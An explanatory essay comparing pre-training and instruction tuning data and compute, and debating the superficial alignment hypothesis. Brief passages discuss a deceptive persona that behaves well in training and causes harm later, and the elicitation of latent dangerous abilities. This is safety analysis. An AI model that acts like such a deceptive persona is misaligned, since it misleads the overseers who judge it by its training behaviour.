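# Pre-training and instruction tuning: how their data differ in scale, and what the small tuning set changes in a language model

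## What pre-training and instruction tuning each train a model to do

A large language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark, and is on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Systems such as ChatGPT and Claude write their replies by picking a likely next token, adding it to the text, and running the program again on the longer text. The program's output depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers that developers set by training the model in stages.

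In pre-training, the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of web pages, books and code. The result is called a base model, which has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. In instruction tuning, also known as supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers then train the base model further on example instructions paired with good responses, so that it learns to answer questions and carry out requests. The instruction tuning dataset is usually well under one percent of the size of the pre-training dataset.

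### Next-token prediction

Pre-training needs no human labels, because the text supplies its own right answers. Take a passage of $T$ tokens, $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_T$. At each position the model receives the true preceding tokens and spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary, and the training program looks up how much of that probability went to the token that really came next. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, writes the loss (the number that training tries to lower) as a sum of negative logarithms, averaged over the training text. For a single passage it is

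$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. This is the cross-entropy loss. After each batch of passages, the program works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss and makes that change, then moves on to the next batch.

As Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) explain in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, each logarithmic term is the length of the code needed to transmit the true token to someone who has the same model. With base-2 logarithms, a token the model gave a probability of one half takes 1 bit, a token given one in a thousand takes about 10 bits, and a token predicted with certainty takes 0 bits.

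A model can lower this loss by learning anything that helps it predict text, including spelling, grammar, facts and the conventions of different genres. For example, a model that gives "Paris" a high probability after "The capital of France is" has a lower loss on that sentence. Genre conventions help because recipes list their ingredients first and quiz sheets follow one question with another.

### The same loss with part of it switched off

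An instruction-tuning example consists of a prompt and a response. The training program joins them into one sequence and runs the same prediction exercise, except that it counts the loss only where the model is predicting a token of the response. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a comparison of open instruction datasets, expresses this as a switch on each term of the sum:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tune}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \,\log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}), \qquad m_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x_t \text{ belongs to the response} \\ 0 & \text{if } x_t \text{ belongs to the prompt} \end{cases}$$

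If every $m_t$ is 1, the loss is the same as in pre-training. Practitioners call this switch a mask. The model still uses the prompt's tokens to predict the response, but it isn't trained to predict what a user will type.

Even the mask is a convention. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) gives prompt and response tokens adjustable weights instead of the usual 0 and 1. In *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) scored the instructions as well as the responses. They tuned Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, on 2,996 examples, and its average score on 18 standard language tests was 48.95 without the mask and 46.58 with it. With another set of 1,030 examples, the gap was smaller, at 49.60 against 48.79. They attributed the gain to less overfitting, meaning that the model memorised less of a small set of responses. These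 differences are modest, and both kinds of training train the model to predict the next token, so the formula is unlikely to explain what separates a base model from an assistant.

The remaining differences are the data and the amount of training. The amount differs a good deal. Lambert gives figures for OLMo 2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. In pre-training the 7-billion-parameter version, each update of the weights used 1,024 rows of 4,096 tokens, or about four million tokens. In tuning, each update used 256 prompts with their responses, which did not fill the rows. The peak learning rate, which governs how far one update moves the weights, fell from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 1 × 10⁻⁵, a factor of thirty. OLMo 2's successor used a higher tuning rate, so the ratio varies, but Lambert gives one to two orders of magnitude as typical. Tuning also involves far fewer updates. Developers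 limit tuning in these ways partly to preserve what the model learned in pre-training.

### One question, two models

In Lambert's illustration, a base model given the text "What is the capital of France?" might continue with "What is the capital of Germany? What is the capital of Italy?" This is a sensible prediction because, on the web, that sentence appears in geography worksheets and quizzes, where another question comes next. It also appears in forum posts and language lessons, where an answer may come next. Nothing in the prompt distinguishes these settings, so the model divides its probability among them, and random sampling determines the continuation.

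Lambert also prints a real case. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a much larger model, received the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush, went on to the governor of Florida, and then wandered through an executive order, a gambling law, the rights of plant breeders and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute made by further training of the same base model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms, and stopped. The fact was available both times. (Tülu 3 had been through later training stages as well, so instruction tuning alone may not account for the whole contrast.)

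A tuned model normally receives a question inside a chat template, a fixed layout that uses special tokens to separate one speaker's text from another's. The surrounding software first adds any standing instructions from the developer, then the question between markers that open and close the user's turn, and finally a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model still predicts the next token. But in the tuning examples a helpful response always followed that last marker, so the likely continuation is now "The capital of France is Paris." and then the marker that ends a turn, at which point the software stops requesting tokens.

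When a developer trains a base model on this one example, the mask excludes the question from the loss. The following probabilities for the response are invented but plausible. The base model assigns "The" a probability of 0.02, a loss of 5.6 bits, because the text could continue differently, perhaps with another quiz question. After "The capital of France is", it assigns "Paris" a probability of 0.9, a loss of 0.15 bits. The marker that ends the turn was very rare in pre-training, so the model assigns it a probability of 0.001, a loss of 10 bits. Training on this example therefore pushes the model mainly to change how it begins a reply and where it ends one, with almost no effect on its geography.

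If the example asked about a country that pre-training never covered instead of France, the model might give the name of the capital a probability of 1 in 2,000, which is a loss of about 11 bits. The loss formula is the same as for France, but here it pushes the model to learn a new fact. So what a model learns from an example depends on what it could already predict.

### The stages around instruction tuning

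Many developers now insert a phase called mid-training between pre-training and instruction tuning. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, define it as an intermediate phase that mixes general text with more specialised data, often code, mathematics and text in instruction format. It is shorter than pre-training and longer than the tuning that follows. *OctoThinker* (2025) repeats a report that the name first appeared in an OpenAI job advertisement in mid-2024.

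Training done after the base model is finished is called post-training, and it usually starts with instruction tuning. Preference training comes next. It uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which a person or another model has judged better, and raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more probable. The grader may be a program that checks a mathematical result or a model trained on human preferences. Preference training and reinforcement learning overlap, since one long-standing way to train on preferences is to use reinforcement learning with a model of those preferences as the grader. Large laboratories also repeat and interleave the stages.

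Mid-training blurs this contrast. Developers generally count it as part of making the base model, and it commonly uses the plain next-token loss. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) applies that loss with no mask even to records formatted as chats. In *Olmo 3*, the report on OLMo 2's successor, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) included instruction data and worked reasoning in this phase. A mid-training mix with such data averaged 50.7 on their tests of base models, against 48.8 for a mix of equal length without it. A recent base model has thus already trained on many questions with answers, and may well reply "Paris" at the first attempt. Lambert said in a December 2024 podcast interview with Timothy B. Lee that the best large base models of the day could do some question answering, whereas those of a year earlier felt like autocomplete. The starting point of any experiment on a base model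 therefore depends on what data its developers mixed in.

### Elicitation and acquisition

Suppose a firm hires two people to keep its accounts. One is an experienced bookkeeper who has never seen the firm's forms and needs only a morning's briefing. The other has never learned bookkeeping and needs a course. If they are each given a blank form on the first day, both may get it wrong in much the same way.

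The briefing corresponds to elicitation, which makes a model reliably show an ability it already has. The course corresponds to acquisition, which gives a model knowledge or an ability it lacked. Donoway and colleagues, who call these eliciting and teaching, point out that a latent ability and an absent one can produce identical scores before tuning, and that scores can rise with more tuning data in both cases. If a model already has a dangerous ability that ordinary prompts fail to bring out, someone with few resources may be able to bring it out. *Bits That Count*, a related study, gives this as a reason to want a measure that distinguishes elicitation from acquisition.

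A wrong answer from a base model is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the knowledge. With the France prompt, the simplest check is to change the request, either by rewording it as "The capital of France is", so that the answer is the natural next word, or by placing a few solved examples before the question. The second method, called in-context learning, steers the model through its prompt without changing its weights.

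Scoring can also mislead. When Ettinger and colleagues put special chat tokens into their mid-training data, the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49.43 to 0. With the same chat layout written in ordinary text, the score was 46.02. The score fell to 0 mainly because the model had begun to emit the special tokens, which disrupted the program that extracts answers for marking. The researchers removed the tokens from mid-training altogether. By contrast, the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes introducing chat tokens during mid-training, with extra steps to stop them from destabilising the larger of its two models.

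Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) give the clearest demonstration in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, where they controlled what their models had learned. They invented countries and capitals and trained two copies of a small model, Pythia-410M, in two steps. First, they trained one copy on 1,000 facts written only as statements ("The capital of A is B") and the other on the same facts in five forms, including a question and a command. Then they trained both copies on the same 1,000 new facts, written only as statements. Both copies recalled the new capitals more than 99 percent of the time when the prompt was a statement to complete. When the prompt was a list entry, "- Capital of X:", a form absent from both copies' training, the first copy scored 0.0 percent and the second 97.7 percent.

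The first copy had stored the facts anyway. When Jang and colleagues replaced the model's internal state just before the answer in the list prompt with the state from the same point in a statement prompt, accuracy rose from zero to 96.3 percent with no change to the weights. Four times as much training on the statements left accuracy on the list prompt at zero. When the earlier training paired every country with the wrong capital, recall of the new facts through two unpractised forms still averaged 68 percent, compared with about 1 percent for the copy trained on statements alone. Practice at answering therefore improved recall of other facts even when the practice answers were false.

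The models were small, with at most about 1.5 billion parameters, and the researchers had planted the facts themselves. Transfer was also limited, as the copy trained on five forms scored only 16.5 percent with "X's capital is". The experiment shows that a model can store a fact and still fail completely to produce it on request. It does not estimate how many of a real base model's errors are of this kind, and some surely occur because the model never learned the fact.

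When a base model fails a test and its tuned version passes, the tuning data may have taught the model the ability, or it may only have prompted the model to use an ability it already had. The second explanation fits the superficial alignment hypothesis, a 2023 claim that a model's knowledge and capabilities come almost entirely from pre-training. Much of the hypothesis's appeal comes from the difference in size between the two datasets, since such a small tuning set seems unlikely to change much.

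## How much data and computing each stage uses

Two recent open models come with token counts for both pre-training and instruction tuning. Ettinger and colleagues documented Olmo 3 almost dataset by dataset. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's paper on its 550-billion-parameter model of the same name, gives enough detail to calculate the total.

| Model | Pre-training tokens | Mid-training and long-context tokens | Instruction tuning tokens | Tuning as a share of all earlier tokens | Source |
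|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Think (2025) | 5.93 trillion | 150 billion | 45.4 billion | 0.75% | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct (2025) | 5.93 trillion | 150 billion | 3.4 billion | 0.06% | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Olmo 3 32B Think (2025) | 5.5 trillion | 200 billion | 45.2 billion | 0.8% | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (2026) | 20 trillion | 33 billion | about 70 billion | 0.35% | *Nemotron 3 Ultra* |

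Olmo 3 Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, while Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly. Long-context training, a short phase on long documents, raised the length of text Olmo 3 can handle from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens. For the 32B model, the developers averaged the weights of two mid-training runs, and later of two tuning runs, but the table includes only one run from each pair.

The Nemotron tuning figure is calculated from published sequence counts and lengths. NVIDIA tuned the model first on 204,800 sequences of 294,912 tokens (60.4 billion tokens), then on 19,200 sequences of 515,000 tokens (9.9 billion). The true total may be somewhat lower if some sequences aren't full, but little space should be unused because each sequence holds several examples packed end to end.

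The pre-training side of the ratio is partly an accident. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that NVIDIA trained a smaller model in the same family on 25 trillion tokens. Ultra's loss began to climb at around 16 trillion tokens, and the engineers never found out why, so they cut the run to 20 trillion. If it had continued to 25 trillion, the same tuning data would have been 0.28 percent of the pre-training data. Small differences between models in this percentage therefore mean little, although the order of magnitude is secure.

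### Examples, tokens and bytes

Instruction datasets are often described by their number of examples, but examples vary in length. LIMA, a 2023 experiment, used 1,000 examples. Flan, an older collection made by fitting existing language tests into question templates, has 56.9 million in the version that Ettinger and colleagues drew on. Those examples average about 300 tokens, for a total of 16.8 billion. Tülu 3's tuning set has 1.95 million examples averaging about 830 tokens, for a total of 1.6 billion.

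The tuning set for Olmo 3 7B Think has 2.27 million examples, 16 percent more than Tülu 3's, but at least fourteen times as many tokens. Almost all of the additional tokens come from reasoning traces, the long worked solutions that precede an answer. The developers generated these traces with other models, chiefly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, and allowed up to 32,000 tokens per response in some of the sets. Flan has 25 times as many examples as the Olmo set but fewer tokens.

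About a third of the Olmo examples, 752,997, are mathematics examples from a collection that gives each problem sixteen different solutions, so they cover only about 47,000 distinct problems. Whether the set counts as large or small depends on what a model learns from additional solutions to a problem it has already seen.

Olmo's developers went through the tuning data twice, and the 45 billion tokens in the table are probably the total processed over both passes rather than the size of the dataset. One tuning run of the 32B model took 36 hours on 256 GPUs, the specialised processors used for training. That works out to about 1,360 tokens a second per GPU if the run processed 45.2 billion tokens in total, or about 2,720 if it processed twice that number. In pre-training, the same model ran at 1,960 tokens a second per GPU, on sequences a quarter as long. Tuning is unlikely to have run faster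 than that, so the dataset probably holds about 23 billion tokens, or 0.4 percent of the number used in the earlier training, at an average of 10,000 tokens per example.

Pre-training totals, like tuning totals, include repeated text, so the ratio between them doesn't compare amounts of distinct text. Olmo's developers included the best web pages up to seven times. The Korean company Upstage, in its *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), describes ten trillion tokens of general pre-training followed by a second pass over the best one trillion.

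The amount of text in a token varies, because each developer's tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) divides text differently. Upstage designed its tokenizer with Korean in mind, and each token covers 5.40 bytes of general Korean text on average, compared with 4.36 for the best tokenizer it tested from a global developer. Upstage reports that global developers' tokenizers need 1.2 to 1.9 times as many tokens as its own for the same Korean text.

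A ratio of tokens can therefore differ from a ratio of bytes when the datasets contain different kinds of text. Suppose tokens average 4.5 bytes in a pre-training set and 3 bytes in a tuning set full of equations and code (the numbers are invented). Tuning data that make up 0.8 percent of the tokens would then make up 0.53 percent of the bytes. Byte counts are also biased, because the standard encoding uses one byte for an English letter and three for a Korean syllable.

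The two stages can also be compared by how many times they update the weights. For Olmo 3 7B, each update covered about four million tokens in pre-training and one million in tuning, which gives roughly 1.5 million updates in pre-training and 45,000 in tuning. Tuning therefore had about 3 percent as many updates as pre-training, a ratio about four times larger than the ratio of tokens. As in OLMo 2, though, each tuning update changed the weights less.

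### What Olmo 3 32B cost in GPU time

The natural unit for computing is the GPU-day, which is one GPU running for one day. The following figures are calculated from the running times that Ettinger and colleagues published for each stage of the 32B model.

| Stage | GPUs and time | GPU-days | Compared with the main run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main pre-training run | 512 for 9.5 days, then 1,024 for 35 days | 40,700 | 100% |
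| Mid-training (two runs) | 1,024 for about 1.5 days | 1,540 | 3.8% |
| Long-context training | 1,024 for about 1 day | 1,020 | 2.5% |
| Instruction tuning (one run) | 256 for 36 hours | 384 | 0.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, Olmo 3 | 224 for about 5 days | 1,120 | 2.8% |
| Further reinforcement learning, Olmo 3.1 | 224 for 21 days | 4,700 | 12% |

Instruction tuning accounts for 0.9 percent of the computing, close to its 0.8 percent share of the tokens. The two shares should be similar because both stages run the same network over existing text, so each token takes about the same amount of arithmetic.

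Counting only one run gives the lowest defensible figure for the stage. The developers ran four at once to compare learning rates, which took 1,536 GPU-days in total, about as much as mid-training. The final model averages the weights from two of the four runs. Preference training, which came between instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, used even less computing. A single job took at most 18 hours on 64 GPUs, or 48 GPU-days.

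Post-training looks much bigger when measured in days. It took about 9 of the 56 days between the start of training and the evaluation of the first Think model, or 16 percent. Some of that time went to evaluation, repeated runs and problems with an unstable cluster. Ettinger and colleagues estimated the cost of the full 56 days at $2.75 million, assuming all 1,024 GPUs were rented throughout at $2 an hour. Dividing that cost evenly by day would assign about $440,000 to post-training, though many of the GPUs weren't working on it.

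The reinforcement learning dataset for the 32B model contained 104,869 prompts, about one for every 21 instruction tuning examples, yet the further run for Olmo 3.1 used twelve times as much GPU time as a tuning run. The prompts come without example answers to copy. For each update, the model wrote eight responses to each of 128 prompts, averaging about 14,600 tokens per response. The further run added 1,550 updates, so the model trained on roughly 23 billion tokens of its own writing.

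That is half as many tokens as in instruction tuning, but each took about 24 times as much GPU time. Reinforcement learning takes longer per token because the model has to generate each response one token after another. In instruction tuning the response already exists, so a GPU can process all of its tokens in parallel. Of the 224 GPUs, 160 only generated text, and the 64 that updated the weights spent three quarters of their time waiting for it.

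Most of that difference disappears when we count arithmetic operations instead of GPU time. By a common rule of thumb, training on a token takes about six operations per weight and generating one takes two more, so each token takes only about a third more operations in reinforcement learning than in instruction tuning. By this estimate, the further reinforcement learning run used about 0.6 percent as many operations as pre-training, but 12 percent as much GPU time. The estimate leaves out responses that the software generated and discarded, so the true figure is higher, but probably still far below 12 percent.

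GPU time also depends on engineering. Ettinger and colleagues first trained the 7B Think model with reinforcement learning in about 15 days, and later repeated the run in 6 days with better software and similar results. GPU time therefore measures a stage's cost well but is a poor guide to how much the model could have learned from it.

### Instruction data inside pre-training

Current models are also trained on instruction data before the tuning stage, which the ratios so far leave out. In Olmo 3's 100-billion-token mid-training mix, the Tülu 3 tuning set supplies 1.1 percent of the tokens, Flan another 5 percent, and reasoning traces from nine sources about 8.3 percent. Together these come to 14.4 billion tokens, more than four times what the developers later used to tune Olmo 3 7B Instruct.

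Another 13.9 billion tokens are questions and answers that language models wrote from other material. The largest source, with 5.9 billion tokens, consists of multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o mini wrote from discussions on academic Reddit forums. It contains 101 million short documents, over 40 times as many as the Think tuning set.

Nemotron 3 Ultra was trained on data in the style of instruction tuning even earlier. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, the data mixes for both phases of pre-training include a category of such data, divided into code, science and general material. If this category made up just 0.35 percent of the pre-training tokens, it would be as large as the entire tuning stage. NVIDIA then added more of this kind of data, including long examples, in the long-context phase.

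NVIDIA also wrote large numbers of new questions modelled on the training portions of public tests. To measure their effect, its researchers continued pre-training a related base model for 100 billion tokens with and without them. The score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, was 41.9 with the new questions and 30.8 without. The average mathematics score was almost unchanged, at 87.9 with them and 87.6 without. The 11-point gain on GPQA came before instruction tuning began and is larger than many of the gains that developers credit to post-training.

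Much of the remaining text is no longer ordinary human writing either. The *Solar Open 2* recipe uses six parts synthetic text to four parts real text. The last phase of its pre-training adds reasoning examples and records of software agents at work.

These changes affect the meaning of the ratio more than its size. If the 14.4 billion tokens of instruction and reasoning data in Olmo 3's mid-training are counted as tuning data instead, the tuning share rises from 0.06 to about 0.3 percent for 7B Instruct and from 0.75 to about 1 percent for 7B Think. Both shares remain small. But a current base model may have learned an ability from instruction examples, so finding that ability in the base model does not show that ordinary web text was enough to produce it.

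### When post-training costs more than pre-training

Pre-training used to take far more computing than post-training, as well as far more data. Until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much computing in pre-training as in post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates such figures from outside the companies that develop the models, and counts only a model's final training run, not experiments.

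The change began around September 2024, when developers found ways to get useful gains from much more reinforcement learning in models that reason at length. Epoch AI illustrated the effect with a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train, roughly its guess for GPT-4.5. It estimated that the new methods would reach similar performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. Post-training would then rise from 1 percent of the pre-training cost to 10 percent because pre-training costs less.

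One estimate cited by Epoch AI is that the computing used for this kind of post-training grows tenfold every four months. At that rate, a stage that starts at 1 percent of pre-training would equal it after eight months. Epoch AI noted that such growth could not last much longer than a year, because post-training would by then use most of the available computing.

Olmo 3.1 Think 32B falls between the old pattern and the new one. Its base model took about 43,300 GPU-days, including mid-training and long-context training. The two tuning runs that led to the final weights and all of the reinforcement learning together took about 6,600 GPU-days. The ratio is roughly 6.5 to 1, and reinforcement learning accounts for almost nine tenths of the 6,600.

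At least one developer has used more computing for post-training than for pre-training. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, reports this for its coding model Composer 1.5 in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026). The company started from the same pre-trained model as Composer 1 and used twenty times as much reinforcement learning. *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that 85 percent of the computing for that model, released in May 2026, went into "additional training and RL".

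The 85 percent figure appears to combine additional next-token prediction with reinforcement learning, and Cursor does not give the split. Composer 2.5 starts from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot, and Cursor describes continuing that model's pre-training before reinforcement learning. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, this extra pre-training used a large dataset of code. Only the statement about Composer 1.5 compares post-training directly with pre-training.

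Cursor doesn't specify whether "computing" means GPU time or arithmetic operations, and for Olmo 3.1 the two measures of reinforcement learning differed by a factor of about twenty. Cursor is also unusual because it builds on existing base models and needs them to do one kind of work, so it has good reason to concentrate its own computing on the later stages.

None of this growth depends on large-scale instruction tuning. Tuning sets have grown, from 1.6 billion tokens for Tülu 3 to about 23 billion for Olmo 3 Think, but in the documented cases instruction tuning still uses less than one percent of the tokens and about one percent of the GPU time. An argument from the small size of the tuning data applies to instruction tuning but does not automatically extend to post-training as a whole. Claims about what reinforcement learning achieves with its larger share need separate evidence.

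Some developers also tune separate teacher models to help train the final model. NVIDIA trained more than ten specialised teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra, and Upstage trained twelve for Solar Open 2, each with its own instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. The final model then generated its own responses, and training moved its token probabilities towards those of the relevant teacher. The 70 billion tokens in the first table don't include the teachers' training data.

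The same difficulty arises when one model generates another's tuning data. Epoch AI asked whether a small model's training computing should include the computing used to train a larger model that generated its data, and left the question open. Olmo 3 Think's 23 billion tokens of tuning data are few compared with its six trillion tokens of pre-training data. But they were selected from the output of models that had already been through pre-training and reinforcement learning, so the token count understates the work that went into producing them.

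### What developers disclose

Most models don't have figures as complete as those in the tables above. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) examined the documentation of 41 model releases from 17 families against 24 criteria from an existing transparency index. GPT-5.6 helped with a first pass, and both researchers then checked every entry. Thirty-seven releases met the criterion for stating the size of the pre-training data. Only two met the criterion for the computing used in the final training run, and only two gave an adequate breakdown by language.

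The criteria are strict, so a developer can publish useful numbers without meeting them. Olmo 3 did not earn the credit for training computing that OLMo 2 had, even though Olmo 3's running times are detailed enough for the GPU-day calculation. Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of successive releases and found that the documentation score fell in 11 and rose in 6.

The audit covered only the pre-training of open-weight models. Individual cases suggest that developers are less forthcoming about instruction tuning. Upstage breaks down its roughly 12 trillion pre-training tokens by phase, but says the composition of its instruction tuning data is outside the scope of its report. The DeepLearning.AI article lists both the additional pre-training data and the fine-tuning data of Composer 2.5 as undisclosed. For closed models such as GPT-4.5, even the pre-training figure comes from outside estimates.

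## The argument that tuning brings out abilities the model already has

In January 2022, OpenAI replaced GPT-3 with InstructGPT, a version trained further on human demonstrations and rankings. In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the company described this training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had but rarely showed in response to prompts. OpenAI thought the training could teach the model little that was new, because it used less than 2 percent as much computing and data as pre-training.

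In steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. The tuning set is tiny compared with the pre-training set.
2. A set that small cannot carry much knowledge or skill.
3. Yet tuning greatly changes the model's behaviour.
4. So the abilities of the tuned model were already in the base model.

### From little data to little change

Premise 1 is true of instruction tuning when the tuning set is measured relative to the pre-training data, but how much a model can learn from a set depends on its absolute size. LIMA's 1,000 examples come to about 750,000 tokens, and a person reading 250 words a minute could finish them in under 40 hours. Olmo 3 Think's tuning set has roughly 23 billion tokens and would take the same person about 130 years of nonstop reading. Both sets are well under one percent of the size of the pre-training data, but it is much harder to believe that a model can learn nothing from the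 larger one.

Premise 2 is most convincing for facts. A tuning set can't teach the capital of a country it never mentions, unless the answer follows from something the model already knows. But a small tuning set can teach a new skill, because a short rule can apply to an unlimited number of cases. In *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the example of a model learning Anthropic's syntax for calling tools, such as a search engine. The model learns this syntax during post-training, because nobody in the pre-training text knows how to use it. The syntax takes little text to describe, and it lets the model do things it couldn't do before.

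Premise 3 is well supported, at least by human judgment. OpenAI's raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Scores on academic tests hardly changed, so the improvement was mostly in following instructions.

This premise also means that a small amount of tuning data does not imply a small change in the model. The five-word instruction "Answer every question in French" changes the language of every answer. The argument must therefore rest on the narrower claim that a small amount of data can add only a little new information. That claim is sound, but a little new information may still be what a model needs to complete an ability.

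The conclusion that the base model already had an ability overlooks the possibility that tuning added the last part of it. An experienced pianist may learn to use an organ's pedals in a few lessons. The short course is evidence of how much the piano training contributed, but the pianist could not play the pedals beforehand. Similarly, a small tuning set is good evidence that pre-training supplied most of what the ability requires, but weaker evidence that the base model already had the complete ability.

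*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) identifies two companion arguments. The first is that developers can tune a model by training an adapter, a small set of added weights that often amounts to less than 1 percent of the model's own. The second is that a well-designed prompt sometimes works without any training. This second argument avoids part of the pianist problem because prompting doesn't change the weights, but a prompt can also supply information the model lacks.

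### Tuning as the choice of a format

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave the superficial alignment hypothesis its name and wording in *LIMA*. They proposed that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, their term for instruction tuning and later training, teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, tuning makes a base model less likely to continue a prompt with, for example, another quiz question, and more likely to give a helpful reply.

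They added a corollary that if the hypothesis is correct and alignment is largely about learning style, one should be able to tune a model "sufficiently" with a "rather small set of examples".

Whether a rise in mathematics scores after tuning is evidence against the hypothesis depends on what counts as a format. A model that writes out its working before it answers often gets more problems right. If writing out the working is a format, the hypothesis allows tuning to raise scores a great deal, but if it is a skill, the same rise is evidence against the hypothesis.

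*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) counts a change as superficial only if adjusting the model's final output layer alone can produce it. Such changes were enough to make answers safe and less toxic, but they fell short of full tuning on school mathematics and on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that a model may already contain knowledge that an adjustment to the last layer can't reach. They restate the hypothesis in terms of the length of the program needed to adapt a model to a task.

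A critic on the forum LessWrong disputed the corollary in *MetaAI: less is less for alignment*. The critic faulted the LIMA experiment for relying on human ratings without standard tests, and also objected on theoretical grounds. Pre-training text includes the words of harmful and deceptive people, so a base model gives some probability to writing as they would. A deceptive person might behave well in all 1,000 examples and still cause harm later, so the examples can't rule that person out. The critic concluded that simple tuning can't ensure safe answers.

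In an exchange under the heading *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, one reader replied to a critic that the hypothesis was never about "ensuring" anything. The critic answered that the hypothesis is false if its corollary is false, whatever the hypothesis means exactly. But the critic also conceded that Zhou and colleagues hadn't defined "sufficiently", and that 80 percent safe answers might satisfy them. LIMA answered 80 percent of 30 sensitive prompts safely after training on only 13 safety examples.

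The reply seems right to me only in part, and the larger problem is the step from the corollary back to the hypothesis.

Zhou and colleagues' corollary also depends on a second condition, that alignment is largely about style. A model could have learned all its abilities in pre-training and still need many examples to use them safely and reliably. The deceptive-person objection assumes that all the characters came from pre-training, so it challenges how well a small tuning set can select among them, not where the model's abilities came from.

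### Tuning as the extraction of valuable behaviour

Lambert holds that post-training extracts and amplifies valuable behaviour in the base model, including reasoning. He calls this the elicitation view. Marks and colleagues illustrate the idea with code. A base model trained on both good and bad programs can write either, but it often writes mediocre code because that is a likely continuation. Post-training makes good code more likely.

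In *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay on his site Interconnects, Lambert compares post-training to the work a Formula 1 team does on its car during a season. Most teams start the year with a new chassis and engine, then spend the season improving the aerodynamics and other systems. The best teams improve their cars more during a season than by switching to a new chassis. Lambert gives the example of OLMoE Instruct, a small open language model whose average test score rose from 35 to 48 when its developers revised the post-training and left most of the pre-training unchanged.

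The word "most" matters because Lambert counts mid-training among the extraction techniques. Part of such a gain may therefore come from the instruction data in that phase.

Lambert rejects the word "superficial" because post-training can change much more than a model's style. A base model trained with reinforcement learning on some mathematics problems learns to write long chains of reasoning, and its scores rise on a range of reasoning tests. A few thousand instruction examples mainly improve scores on a narrow group of tests that reward pleasing answers. He thinks Zhou and colleagues had some of the right intuitions but left casual readers with the wrong lesson about how much post-training can achieve.

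The opposing view is that post-training teaches skills. Evidence for this view includes OpenMathInstruct 2, a dataset with which mathematics scores kept improving as the number of examples grew to about 14 million. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) also found that models improved steadily with more examples in mathematics, coding and other tasks, and used new knowledge better after suitable post-training. They called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification".

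Lambert accepts that post-training can teach new skills, but thinks it is usually safer to assume that the model already encountered them in pre-training. He notes that most of the gain in the mathematics experiment came from the early examples, and that reinforcement learning on a few thousand prompts reaches much higher scores. Neither point is conclusive, because early gains are also largest when people or models learn something new, and a few thousand prompts can involve a lot of training. The model also trains on the many long answers it writes to those prompts, as Olmo 3.1 did.

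Lambert has since narrowed his claim. In the September 2026 version of his textbook, he expects the elicitation view to hold only for lighter post-training, such as adapting a model to a particular use. He cites DeepSeek R1, an early reasoning model whose reinforcement learning took about 5 percent as many GPU hours as its pre-training, and he expects that share to keep growing in frontier models.

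### Tuning as the choice of a character

Marks and colleagues propose that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas, because predicting the text of a novel or a forum thread requires some representation of the people in it. In their account, post-training then selects and refines one of these personas, the Assistant. According to Anthropic's summary of their essay, these refinements fall "roughly within the space of existing personas".

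In the formal statement, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. For two candidate characters, a malicious programmer $m$ and a competent assistant $a$, Bayes' rule gives the odds after $n$ examples with prompts $x_i$ and responses $y_i$:

$$\frac{P(m \mid \text{examples})}{P(a \mid \text{examples})} = \frac{P(m)}{P(a)} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(y_i \mid x_i, m)}{P(y_i \mid x_i, a)}$$

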